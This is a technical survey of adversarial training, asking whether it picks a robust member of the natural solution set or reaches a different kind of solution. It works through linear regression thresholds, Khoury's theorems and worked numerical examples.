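# Does adversarial training pick a robust solution that natural training could also have found, or reach a different kind of solution?

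## The question and the terms it needs

An adversarial example is an input that differs very slightly from an ordinary one but that a machine-learning model gets wrong. The best-known examples are images. A classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of several classes, may label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy in which an attacker has shifted each pixel a little. High accuracy on ordinary images does not rule out such errors. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) trained a small neural network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It labelled 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack altered them.

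Adversarial training defends a model against attacks by including them in training. It fits the model to the slightly altered version of each training example that the model handles worst, rather than to the original example. The resulting models usually resist attack better. It is less obvious whether they are a different kind of model or just a more careful choice among models that ordinary training could also have produced.

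### Two training problems

Let the training data be $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its correct label. The model has adjustable weights $\theta$, and a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly it does on one example. Natural training, which many papers call standard or clean training, minimises the average loss on the examples as given:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

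Adversarial training first lets an imagined adversary add a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each input, of size at most $\varepsilon$, and then minimises the loss that remains:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only with respect to a specified norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each pixel separately, while under the $\ell_2$ norm it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Mądry and colleagues state the objective as an expectation over the data distribution, and trace its form to Abraham Wald's work on robust optimisation in the 1930s and 1940s. In practice, training replaces this expectation with an average over the sample.

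The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is the fitting of the model. For a linear model one can write the inner maximum down exactly. For a neural network the loss has many separate peaks as a function of the input, so the usual approach is to approximate the maximum by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original input $x$, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a small step that raises the loss, and moves back to the nearest permitted point if the step has gone too far. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each step is

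$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\!\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $B(x,\varepsilon)$ is the ball of permitted inputs and $\Pi$ is the projection back into it. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 within a radius of 0.3. The optimiser then updates the weights as though the perturbed inputs were the training data.

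That last step needs a justification, because the perturbations depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, says that if the loss is continuously differentiable, the gradient at an exact inner maximiser gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. Networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) have kinks, and PGD finds only approximate maximisers, so neither condition holds here. The case for the method is therefore experimental. In the 2017 version of the paper, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs ended at points far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This suggests that a much worse perturbation would be hard to find by gradient methods. They acknowledge that it does not prove there is none, and claims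 that a network is robust usually carry the same qualification.

### Why a perfect fit is not unique

A model interpolates when it predicts the label of every training example correctly, meaning the right class in classification or the exact number in regression. We call the set of all such models the natural solution set. This set is usually very large when a model has more weights than there are training examples.

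The smallest example has one data point, $x = (1, 1)$ with label 1, and a linear model with two weights, which predicts $w_1 + w_2$ on this input. Every weight vector with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fits perfectly, including $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(3, -2)$. A perturbation of the input with $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon$ can change the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which is about $0.7\varepsilon$ for the first vector and $3.6\varepsilon$ for the second.

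The general linear case works the same way. If the training inputs are the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$, with $d > n$ and the rows linearly independent, then the system $Xw = y$ has infinitely many solutions. Adding a nonzero vector $u$ with $Xu = 0$ to any solution leaves the predictions on the training data unchanged but changes the predictions on some other inputs. Neural networks have at least as much freedom. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of dimension $d$. It follows that, given $m$ further inputs, a network with $2(n+m)+d$ weights can fit the training labels while giving the further inputs any labels.

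Trained networks have this capacity in practice too. The same researchers trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached 100% training accuracy with both the true labels and random ones. Test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, roughly chance, after training on the random ones.

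If the data leave so much open, something else must determine which model training produces. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) treat this as a textbook case of underdetermination, and distinguish the models that an architecture can express from those that the learning algorithm can reach. What the algorithm can reach matters throughout this report, where "the reached solution" means the model that a given optimiser arrives at from its usual starting point.

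Linear regression shows how an optimiser can select one perfect fit without an explicit rule for doing so. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is widely used in deep learning, updates the weights using one or a few examples at a time. For a linear model, each update adds a multiple of some training input to $w$. If $w$ starts at zero, it always has the form $X^\top\alpha$, a weighted sum of training inputs. A perfect fit must then satisfy $XX^\top\alpha = y$, which has exactly one solution, and the resulting $w$ is the shortest of all perfect fits in the $\ell_2$ norm. In the two-weight example, SGD moves from the origin along the direction $(1,1)$ and stops at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. It can reach $(3,-2)$ only from a different starting point. More generally, gradient descent in linear regression converges to the perfect fit closest to its starting point (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit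 Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). Implicit bias is an optimiser's tendency to reach some perfect fits rather than others, even though they all have the same loss.

The starting point can matter a great deal for networks as well. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained the same network on the same CIFAR-10 images with plain SGD, starting either from the usual random initialisation or from a network that had first learned random labels for partly blanked copies of the images. Both runs reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, but test accuracy was 84.8% from the random initialisation and 56.0% from the pretrained weights. Adding data augmentation and a penalty on large weights raised these to 94.7% and 94.2%, so the rest of the training recipe also affects the outcome.

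Researchers disagree about how much the optimiser contributes to good performance on new data. An alternative view is that most of the perfect fits available to a given architecture already perform well, so almost any method of finding one would work. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated the test accuracy of randomly drawn perfect fits for small networks with binary weights. The advantage of gradient training over random drawing generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) also looks for an explanation in the model rather than the algorithm. But both papers concern accuracy on unperturbed data. A typical perfect fit could be accurate and still easy to attack, so neither result settles which fits are robust. It seems safest to assume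 that the solution training reaches depends jointly on the optimiser, starting point and architecture.

### Khoury's question

Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, asked whether solutions to the robust objective are "qualitatively different" from those that natural training finds, or whether adversarial training would merely "choose a robust solution from the space of solutions to the natural problem". Khoury proved results for linear regression, where the answer depends on the perturbation radius, and compared trained image networks by experiment.

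Both halves of the question can be true, because one concerns the solutions that natural training reaches and the other concerns all the solutions that fit the natural training data. For example, an adversarially trained model could fit every natural training example and still be quite unlike any model that natural training reaches.

The question has three possible answers. Adversarial training may reach the same solution as natural training. It may reach a different member of the natural solution set, which natural training could have found but did not. Or it may reach a solution outside that set, giving up a perfect fit to the natural data in exchange for robustness.

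The answer depends on the model and the data. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) describes a linear setting with Gaussian-mixture data and $\ell_2$ perturbations, where both kinds of training converge to the same direction. It then proves that, on a certain kind of structured data, natural training leads a two-layer network to a non-robust solution, while adversarial training leads it to a robust one.

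### Robust fits are natural fits

A training example $x_i$ is a natural error if the classifier mislabels it, and a robust error if the classifier mislabels at least one input within $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$. Any classifier with zero robust training error therefore also has zero natural training error, which narrows the possible answers.

The ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_i$ contains $x_i$ itself, so a classifier that labels every point of the ball correctly also labels $x_i$ correctly. This holds for every $i$.

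So the classifiers that fit the training data robustly form a subset of the natural solution set. Raising $\varepsilon$ can remove classifiers from this subset but never add any, because a larger ball contains the smaller one. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the subset is the whole natural solution set. A classifier that fits the training data need not fit it robustly. If the two-weight model classifies by the sign of its prediction, both $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(3,-2)$ label $(1,1)$ as positive. The decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, lies about 1.41 from this example for the first pair of weights and 0.28 for the second, so only the first is a robust fit at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

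The same reasoning applies to the whole data distribution as well as the training sample. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) states that every classifier's robust error is at least as large as its natural error. The paper calls the difference boundary error, which is the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary. For a classifier in the natural solution set, all robust training error is boundary error, so choosing a robust member of the set means choosing one whose boundary stays away from the training examples.

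If a robust fit exists, the optimiser minimises the adversarial objective, and only robust fits minimise that objective, then adversarial training must end inside the natural solution set. It can end outside that set only if at least one of these conditions fails.

A robust fit may not exist, for instance because two training examples with different labels lie so close together that their balls overlap.

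The optimiser may also fail. The proof requires the classifier to be right on the entire ball, but PGD is an approximate attack and does not check every point. A network that is right on every perturbed input PGD finds may therefore still be wrong at the centre.

The remaining possibility is that the loss penalises something other than classification errors. Minimising the number of errors directly is computationally intractable, so training uses a smoother substitute. For two classes, the logistic loss tracks robust errors fairly well. Any example with a robust error contributes a worst-case loss of at least $\log 2$, so once the average worst-case loss over $n$ training examples falls below $(\log 2)/n$, no robust errors remain. The squared loss used in regression penalises any movement of the prediction away from the label, even if the class would stay the same. *Interpolation can hurt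 robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) notes that adversarial training in linear regression makes interpolation infeasible unless one already knows the true function, whereas adversarially trained logistic classifiers may still interpolate.

All of this concerns training data. The inequality between natural and robust error also holds on new data, but it compares two errors of one classifier, so it can't show which of two classifiers will do better. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives an example in which the true function has no natural or robust error, but a model that fits perturbed copies of a few training points has a large error on new points. A robust fit can therefore belong to the natural solution set and still do worse on new, unperturbed inputs than the model natural training finds.

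### What would count as a different kind of solution

"Qualitatively different" needs a meaning that one can check, and several checks are available. They need not agree.

Training fit is the only direct check on whether the adversarially trained model is still in the natural solution set. The model is in that set exactly when it still fits every natural training example.

Comparing weights works well for linear models, where the weight vector determines the predictions. For a linear classifier, only the vector's direction matters, since doubling every weight doesn't move the decision boundary. For networks, the comparison can be misleading because, as Vardi points out, many different sets of weights typically represent the same function. For example, reordering a network's hidden units changes the list of weights but not the function.

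Features are the intermediate quantities that a network computes between input and label. Two networks can assign the same label to every training image while relying on different properties of those images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) attributes the tension between robustness and accuracy to intrinsic differences between the features that naturally and adversarially trained models learn.

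Two classifiers can fit the training data equally well and still have different decision boundaries. A training example's margin is its distance to the boundary, and a robust fit is one in which every margin exceeds the perturbation radius. Zhang, Xing and colleagues illustrate the difference in boundaries with two classifiers, one from natural training and one from their own variant of adversarial training. Neither makes natural errors on the training data, but the adversarially trained one has a different boundary and makes fewer robust errors.

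Two numbers measure how well a model performs on new data. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test examples that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius. For neural networks, researchers estimate robust accuracy with strong attacks. Stability alone is a poor substitute for either measure, because a useless classifier that gives every input the same label also never changes its answer under attack.

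## Linear regression: when the two objectives share a solution

In linear regression, the adversary's best perturbation has an exact formula, so we can calculate whether adversarial training ends inside the natural solution set. The answer depends on the perturbation radius and the norm used to measure it. Here the model predicts $w^\top x$ and the loss is the squared error. As before, the $n$ training inputs are linearly independent and have $d > n$ features.

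### The robust loss in closed form

Take one example with residual $r = y - w^\top x$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the prediction by $w^\top\delta$. The largest change that a perturbation of size one can cause is the dual norm of the weights,

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w^\top\delta .$$

A perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ can therefore shift the prediction by any amount between $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ and $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The most harmful choice pushes the prediction further away from the label, which raises the absolute error from $|r|$ to $|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*$. Squaring this and averaging over the examples gives the robust loss:

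$$R_\varepsilon(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(|y_i - w^\top x_i| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\right)^2 .$$

The dual of the $\ell_2$ norm is the $\ell_2$ norm, because the worst perturbation points along $w$. The dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights, because the adversary can move every feature by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the error.

Multiplying out the square shows how the robust loss differs from older methods:

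$$R_\varepsilon(w) = \frac1n\sum_i r_i^2 \;+\; 2\varepsilon\|w\|_*\,\frac1n\sum_i |r_i| \;+\; \varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2 .$$

Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ to the natural loss, and the Lasso adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$. The robust loss also adds a penalty on large weights, but neither method has its middle term, the product of the dual norm and the average absolute residual. Most of the results below follow from that term.

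If $w$ fits every unperturbed example perfectly, its robust loss is $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$. This is positive for any nonzero $w$, because some allowed perturbation changes the prediction. The perfect fit with the lowest robust loss is the minimum-norm interpolator, which has the smallest dual norm. Adversarial training stays in the natural solution set unless some imperfect fit has a lower robust loss.

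### The radius up to which training interpolates

For small radii, no imperfect fit does better. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, showed that there is a positive radius below which the minimum-norm interpolator solves the adversarial problem. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, then found the exact value. Their formula uses the dual problem

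$$\max_\alpha \; \alpha^\top y \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|X^\top\alpha\| \le 1 ,$$

whose maximum equals the dual norm of the minimum-norm interpolator. The entry $\hat\alpha_i$ of its solution acts as a price. It gives the rate at which that norm grows when label $y_i$ increases. The theorem is that the minimum-norm interpolator minimises $R_\varepsilon$ if and only if

$$0 < \varepsilon \le \bar\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n\,\max_i|\hat\alpha_i|} .$$

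To see where the formula comes from, suppose the model misses each label by a small amount $\eta_i$. The middle term of the robust loss rises by about $2\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_*\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|\eta_i|$, where $\hat w$ is the interpolator. The weights can then become shorter by about $\sum_i\hat\alpha_i\eta_i$, which lowers the last term by about $2\varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|_*\sum_i\hat\alpha_i\eta_i$. The increase is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the decrease to $\varepsilon^2$, so the increase is larger for small radii. The decrease is largest relative to the increase when the model misses only the label with the largest $|\hat\alpha_i|$, and this begins to lower the loss when $\varepsilon\max_i|\hat\alpha_i|$ exceeds $1/n$.

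Ribeiro and colleagues make the argument rigorous with subgradients. A subgradient of a convex function at a point is the slope of a line or plane that touches the function there and never rises above it. At a kink there are many. For example, $|r|$ has every slope from $-1$ to $1$ as a subgradient at $r = 0$. A convex function has its minimum exactly where zero is a subgradient. The robust loss is convex, because it averages maxima of convex functions. At the interpolator its subgradients have the form

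$$2\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_*\left(\tfrac1n X^\top\rho + \varepsilon g\right),$$

where each $\rho_i$ can be any number between $-1$ and $1$, and $g$ is any subgradient of the dual norm at $\hat w$. Duality supplies one such $g$, namely $X^\top\hat\alpha$. The choice $\rho = -n\varepsilon\hat\alpha$ then makes the bracket zero, and it is permissible as long as $n\varepsilon|\hat\alpha_i| \le 1$ for every $i$. For larger radii this choice breaks the limit on $\rho$, and the linear independence of the inputs rules out any other.

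The last step needs care when the dual problem has several solutions, as it may under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, state the threshold with the smallest value of $\max_i|\alpha_i|$ among all dual solutions. For $\ell_2$ perturbations the dual solution is unique and the threshold has an explicit form:

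$$\bar\varepsilon = \frac{\|\hat w\|_2}{n\,\max_i\left|\left((XX^\top)^{-1}y\right)_i\right|} .$$

Ridge regression and the Lasso have no such threshold. Their objectives lack the middle term, so a small error adds only its square to the loss, and shrinking the weights slightly lowers the objective for any positive $\lambda$. They approach an interpolating solution only as $\lambda$ tends to zero.

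By the theorem, the answer to Khoury's question for small radii depends on the norm. Under $\ell_2$ perturbations, adversarial training and natural gradient descent from the origin reach the same solution, the perfect fit with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm. Under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, adversarial training returns a perfect fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, which is usually a different member of the natural solution set. With one example, $x = (2,1)$ and $y = 1$, natural gradient descent reaches $(0.4, 0.2)$, while $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training reaches $(0.5, 0)$ for any radius below 2. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes the natural model's prediction by up to $0.6\varepsilon$ and the adversarially trained model's by up to $0.5\varepsilon$. Under an $\ell_2$ perturbation of the same size, the natural model's prediction changes less, by up to about $0.45\varepsilon$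 compared with $0.5\varepsilon$.

Stefansson and colleagues also show that adversarial regression and the square-root Lasso are two ends of a family of methods. The square-root Lasso minimises the root-mean-square residual plus a multiple of $\|w\|_1$. It corresponds to an adversary with a shared budget, one that may perturb some examples by more than $\varepsilon$ as long as the root-mean-square perturbation size is at most $\varepsilon$. The square-root Lasso interpolates up to a radius at least as large as $\bar\varepsilon$, and usually larger, even though its adversary is stronger. Both adversaries do equal damage to a perfect fit, but the one with a shared budget can do more damage to an imperfect fit by concentrating on the examples it fits worst, so moving away from a perfect fit increases the loss more.

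### From interpolation to the zero solution

At very large radii, adversarial training gives up on the data altogether. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that $w = 0$ minimises the robust loss if and only if

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1} ,$$

with the numerator in the perturbation norm. A model with zero weights predicts zero for every input, and no perturbation can change that. Moving to small weights $w$ improves the fit, lowering the loss by about $\frac2n y^\top Xw$, which is at most $\frac2n\|X^\top y\|\,\|w\|_*$. It also gives the adversary something to exploit, which costs about $\frac2n\varepsilon\|y\|_1\|w\|_*$. Above the stated radius the cost is at least as large as the gain in every direction.

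With a single training example, the two radii coincide. Let $\|x\|_2 = 1$, $y = 1$ and $w = ax$. The square root of the robust loss under $\ell_2$ perturbations is then $|1-a| + \varepsilon|a|$, which has constant slope $\varepsilon - 1$ between $a = 0$ and $a = 1$. The loss is minimized at the perfect fit $a = 1$ when $\varepsilon < 1$ and at $a = 0$ when $\varepsilon > 1$, so the solution jumps from the perfect fit to zero as $\varepsilon$ passes 1. With more examples, the two radii usually differ, and the weights shrink between them.

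Ribeiro and colleagues lowered the radius in experiments on synthetic Gaussian data with 60 examples and 200 features. The training error of adversarial regression fell abruptly to zero at the predicted interpolation threshold $\bar\varepsilon$, while that of ridge regression and the Lasso declined gradually. They found the same behaviour in four other settings, including one that predicted a wheat trait from genetic data. In all of their examples, the threshold relative to the typical size of the inputs rose with the number of features. Models with many more features than data points can therefore still fit the training data perfectly when trained against larger perturbations.

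Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön observed the change at the upper radius in a dataset on diabetes progression, which has ten measurements for each of 442 patients. Ridge coefficients decayed slowly towards zero as the penalty grew, whereas under $\ell_2$ adversarial training all the coefficients dropped to zero at a radius of about 0.3.

Between these extremes, adversarial regression closely resembles the older methods. On the diabetes data, the coefficient paths from $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training and the Lasso are almost indistinguishable, and both methods set many coefficients exactly to zero. The middle term of the robust loss explains the resemblance. If the labels are positive, each feature averages zero over the data, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its label, then every residual is positive and the average absolute residual equals the average label, whatever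 the weights are. The middle term is then a constant times $\|w\|_*$, which for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations is the Lasso's penalty.

To guarantee a small prediction error, the Lasso needs a penalty proportional to the noise level, which is usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training with a radius proportional to $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$ that does not depend on the noise level. For large $n$ this radius is above the interpolation threshold, so the solution it gives is outside the natural solution set. This is consistent with *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026), which derives a lower bound on the adversarial error of any interpolating method when labels are noisy.

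### A two-point example

Two training points are enough to show that adversarial regression can leave the natural solution set when it has no need to. Let

$$x_1 = (2,0,0),\; y_1 = 1, \qquad x_2 = (0,1,0),\; y_2 = -1,$$

with $\ell_2$ perturbations. The minimum-norm interpolator is $\hat w = (0.5, -1, 0)$, of length $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.118$. Here $XX^\top$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so $(XX^\top)^{-1}y = (0.25, -1)$ and the interpolation threshold is $1.118/2 \approx 0.559$. The zero solution takes over at $\|(2,-1,0)\|_2/2 \approx 1.118$.

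Labels of $\pm1$ also allow the model to act as a classifier, through the sign of its prediction. The margin of a training example is then $|w^\top x|/\|w\|_2$. The solutions at several radii are:

| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Solution $w$ | Predictions | Margin of $x_1$ | Margin of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.559 | $(0.50, -1.00, 0)$ | 1.00, −1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | $(0.50, -0.61, 0)$ | 1.00, −0.61 | 1.27 | 0.77 |
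| 1.0 | $(0.31, -0.23, 0)$ | 0.62, −0.23 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.118 and above | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 0, 0 | none | none |

At $\varepsilon = 0.8$ the interpolator is a robust classifier. Both of its margins are 0.89, so no permitted perturbation changes either predicted class. Adversarial training at the same $\varepsilon$ instead produces a model that misses the second label by 0.39 and is not robust at that radius. Its smaller margin is 0.77, so a perturbation of size 0.8 can flip the predicted class of $x_2$.

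The squared loss causes this. Under the interpolator, the worst perturbation moves the prediction on $x_2$ from $-1$ to about $-0.11$, which still has the correct sign but gives a squared error of 0.8. Shrinking the second weight lowers the average robust loss from 0.80 to 0.72, even though it worsens the margin. The price vector, with entries 0.22 for $x_1$ and $-0.89$ for $x_2$, shows that $x_2$ is affected more, because a short input needs a large weight to reach a label of size one. The natural solution set still contains the robust fits, but that result concerns classification, and the minimiser of this loss at $\varepsilon = 0.8$ is not a robust fit.

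The example also contradicts a bound from Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, who stated that interpolation is optimal at any radius below the smallest nonzero entry of $X$. That entry is 1 here, but the solution no longer interpolates at radius 0.8. They were still right that a positive threshold exists, since the 2023 theorem proves this and gives the exact value.

### Why the optimiser stops mattering

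Khoury also shows, in Theorem 5, that for $\ell_2$ perturbations and labels of $\pm1$, adversarial training almost always removes the optimiser's influence on which solution training reaches.

Any weight vector splits into a part in the row space of $X$, which is a weighted sum of training inputs, and a part orthogonal to all of them. Removing a nonzero orthogonal part shortens the vector without changing any training prediction. The natural loss therefore stays the same, but the robust loss strictly falls because it increases with $\|w\|_2$. So every solution of the $\ell_2$ adversarial problem lies in the row space, which is why the third weight in the two-point example is zero.

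The rest of the theorem describes the shape of the loss. Each equation $x_i^\top w = y_i$ defines a hyperplane in weight space, and together these hyperplanes cut the space into cells. Within a cell the sign of every residual is fixed, and away from $w = 0$ the loss is smooth. The loss has kinks where cells meet. On its own, the middle term isn't convex, since it is zero both at the origin and at every perfect fit. Khoury calculates the curvature inside each cell and shows that the other terms always compensate, so that the whole loss is convex. It can be flat in some direction only inside the cell that contains the origin, and only in these cases:

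- For radii below $1/\|\hat w\|_2$, where $\hat w$ is the minimum-norm interpolator, strict convexity fails along two line segments. Both lie outside the row space and have a nonzero gradient, so they cannot contain a solution.
- At exactly $1/\|\hat w\|_2$, it fails along the segment from the origin to $\hat w$, which may contain solutions.
- For larger radii the loss is strictly convex everywhere.

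The solution is therefore unique except possibly at one radius. In the single-example case above, that radius is $\varepsilon = 1$, where the loss is constant from zero to the perfect fit and every point in between is a solution. In the two-point example, the corresponding radius is 0.894. The loss at that radius equals 1 all along the segment from zero to the perfect fit but is lower elsewhere, so the solution is still unique.

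Any optimiser that reliably minimises convex functions must therefore reach the same weights from any starting point. This holds for arbitrarily small positive radii, but the theorem does not bound how long convergence takes. Perfect fits differ in the objective only through the term $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$, so with a tiny radius, an optimiser that starts far from the row space may take a very long time to reach it.

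The result doesn't carry over to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. For the single example $x = (1,1)$ with label 1, the weights $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ all fit perfectly and have $\ell_1$ norm 1, so they have the same robust loss. Which one training finds again depends on the optimiser. Khoury expected this kind of non-uniqueness, which also occurs in the Lasso.

### Khoury's learning problem

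A classification problem that Wilson and colleagues constructed in 2017 shows how much the choice of perfect fit can matter. They used it to compare the accuracy of optimisers, and Khoury used it to compare their robustness. The model is a linear regression on labels of $\pm1$, with these features:

- Feature 1 equals the label.
- Features 2 and 3 equal 1 for every example.
- Each example also has five features of its own, which are zero for all other examples. A positive example has a 1 in one of the five, and a negative example has a 1 in all five.

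Let $n_+$ and $n_-$ be the numbers of positive and negative training examples, with more positives than negatives. Three perfect fits are of interest.

The ideal solution puts weight 1 on the first feature and ignores the rest. It classifies every new example correctly, and an adversary needs a perturbation of size 1, in either the $\ell_2$ or the $\ell_\infty$ norm, to change the result.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, RMSprop and Adagrad rescale the step for each weight according to its past gradients. Starting from the origin, they give a weight of magnitude $1/4$ to every feature that is nonzero somewhere in the training data. The weights on features unique to a training example have the sign of its label. The model fits the training data by memorising these features, which are useless on new examples. On a new example it predicts $(y+2)/4$, which is always positive, so it misclassifies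 every new negative example.

Gradient descent and other non-adaptive methods reach the minimum-norm interpolator, which puts most of its weight on the first feature and a little on all the others. Khoury shows that this solution classifies every new example correctly if the training set contains at least one example of each class.

Khoury's Theorems 1 and 3 give the exact perturbation size that each solution withstands on a correctly classified new example. For the adaptive solution the $\ell_\infty$ radius is $3/(3+n_++5n_-)$. The stated $\ell_2$ radius is

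$$\frac{\sqrt{9n_+ + 1125n_- + 27}}{25n_- + n_+ + 3} ,$$

but this appears to contain an error. The distance from a point to a linear boundary is the absolute prediction divided by the length of the weight vector. Here the prediction is $3/4$ and the length is $\tfrac14\sqrt{3+n_++5n_-}$, so the radius should be

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3+n_++5n_-}} .$$

The proof merges the five features of each negative example into one feature with weight $-5$ but later counts them as five again, so the published value is always somewhat too large. With 80 positive and 20 negative examples, it is 0.26 instead of 0.22. The published and corrected values both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the adaptive solution still loses its robustness as the dataset grows.

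For gradient descent, the radii instead approach constants: 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm and $1/4$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The table below compares the three solutions for 80 positive and 20 negative training examples. Where a cell has two values, the first is for new positive examples and the second is for new negative examples.

| Solution | $\|w\|_2$ | $\|w\|_1$ | $\ell_2$ radius | $\ell_\infty$ radius |
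|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3.38 | 45.75 | 0.22, misclassified | 0.016, misclassified |
| Gradient descent | 0.97 | 3.76 | 1.03, 0.91 | 0.26, 0.24 |
| Ideal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The adaptive solution does not resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks well, though Khoury remarks that one might have expected it to, because none of its weights is large. Resistance to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations requires a small sum of absolute weights (the dual norm). The adaptive solution spreads equal weights over every available feature, so this sum is large.

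#### What adversarial training finds

Adversarial training with $\ell_2$ perturbations can't return the ideal solution, which lies outside the row space. The table shows why the robust loss does not favour it: the gradient-descent solution is slightly shorter. Khoury's Theorem 7 gives the exact radii at which adversarial training returns the gradient-descent solution. The formula is long, but a simpler condition is sufficient. If there are $c$ times as many positive as negative examples, the two procedures agree whenever

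$$\varepsilon \le \min\left(\frac{2c}{1+c},\, \frac{2}{1+c}\right).$$

The right-hand side is 1 for balanced classes and 0.4 when there are four positives to each negative. The exact threshold for 80 positive and 20 negative examples is 0.425, which matches the general formula of Ribeiro and colleagues. Imbalance lowers the threshold because the fit depends more on each example of the rarer class. The largest entries of the dual vector then belong to the negative examples, so theirs are the first labels that adversarial training benefits from not fitting exactly.

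Above the threshold, $\ell_2$ adversarial training finds a solution outside the natural solution set. Its solution must lie in the row space, where the only perfect fit is the gradient-descent solution, which no longer minimises the robust loss. As in the two-point example, a solution doesn't have to be outside the natural set to be robust. The gradient-descent solution has a margin of 1.03 on every training example, far more than a radius of 0.5 requires.

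Khoury left $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training for future work, but the threshold theorem settles it for this problem. No feature exceeds 1 in absolute value, so a prediction of $\pm1$ requires $\|w\|_1 \ge 1$. The ideal solution has $\|w\|_1 = 1$, and no other perfect fit does, because every other feature either is zero for some examples or does not distinguish the classes. The ideal solution is therefore the unique minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolator.

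The threshold follows from the dual problem, which has many solutions here. One is $\alpha = y/n$, whose entries all have size $1/n$. No dual solution has a smaller largest entry, so $\bar\varepsilon = 1$. For every positive radius below 1, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training therefore has the ideal solution as its only minimiser. The minimum in the version by Stefansson and colleagues matters because another dual solution, which puts all its weight on a single example, would give a threshold of only $1/n$.

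Here adversarial training clearly finds a robust solution that also solves the natural objective but that natural training does not reach. Neither gradient descent nor adaptive methods find the ideal solution when started from the origin, however much data they have. Adversarial training's success depends on how well the $\ell_\infty$ norm suits a problem in which one feature carries all the information.

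### Training against one norm and facing another

The closed form also applies to new data. Under a test-time attack of radius $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$, the root-mean-square error exceeds its value on unperturbed inputs by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that bounds the attack. Adversarial training reduces the dual norm of $w$ for the attack assumed in training, which may differ from the attack at test time.

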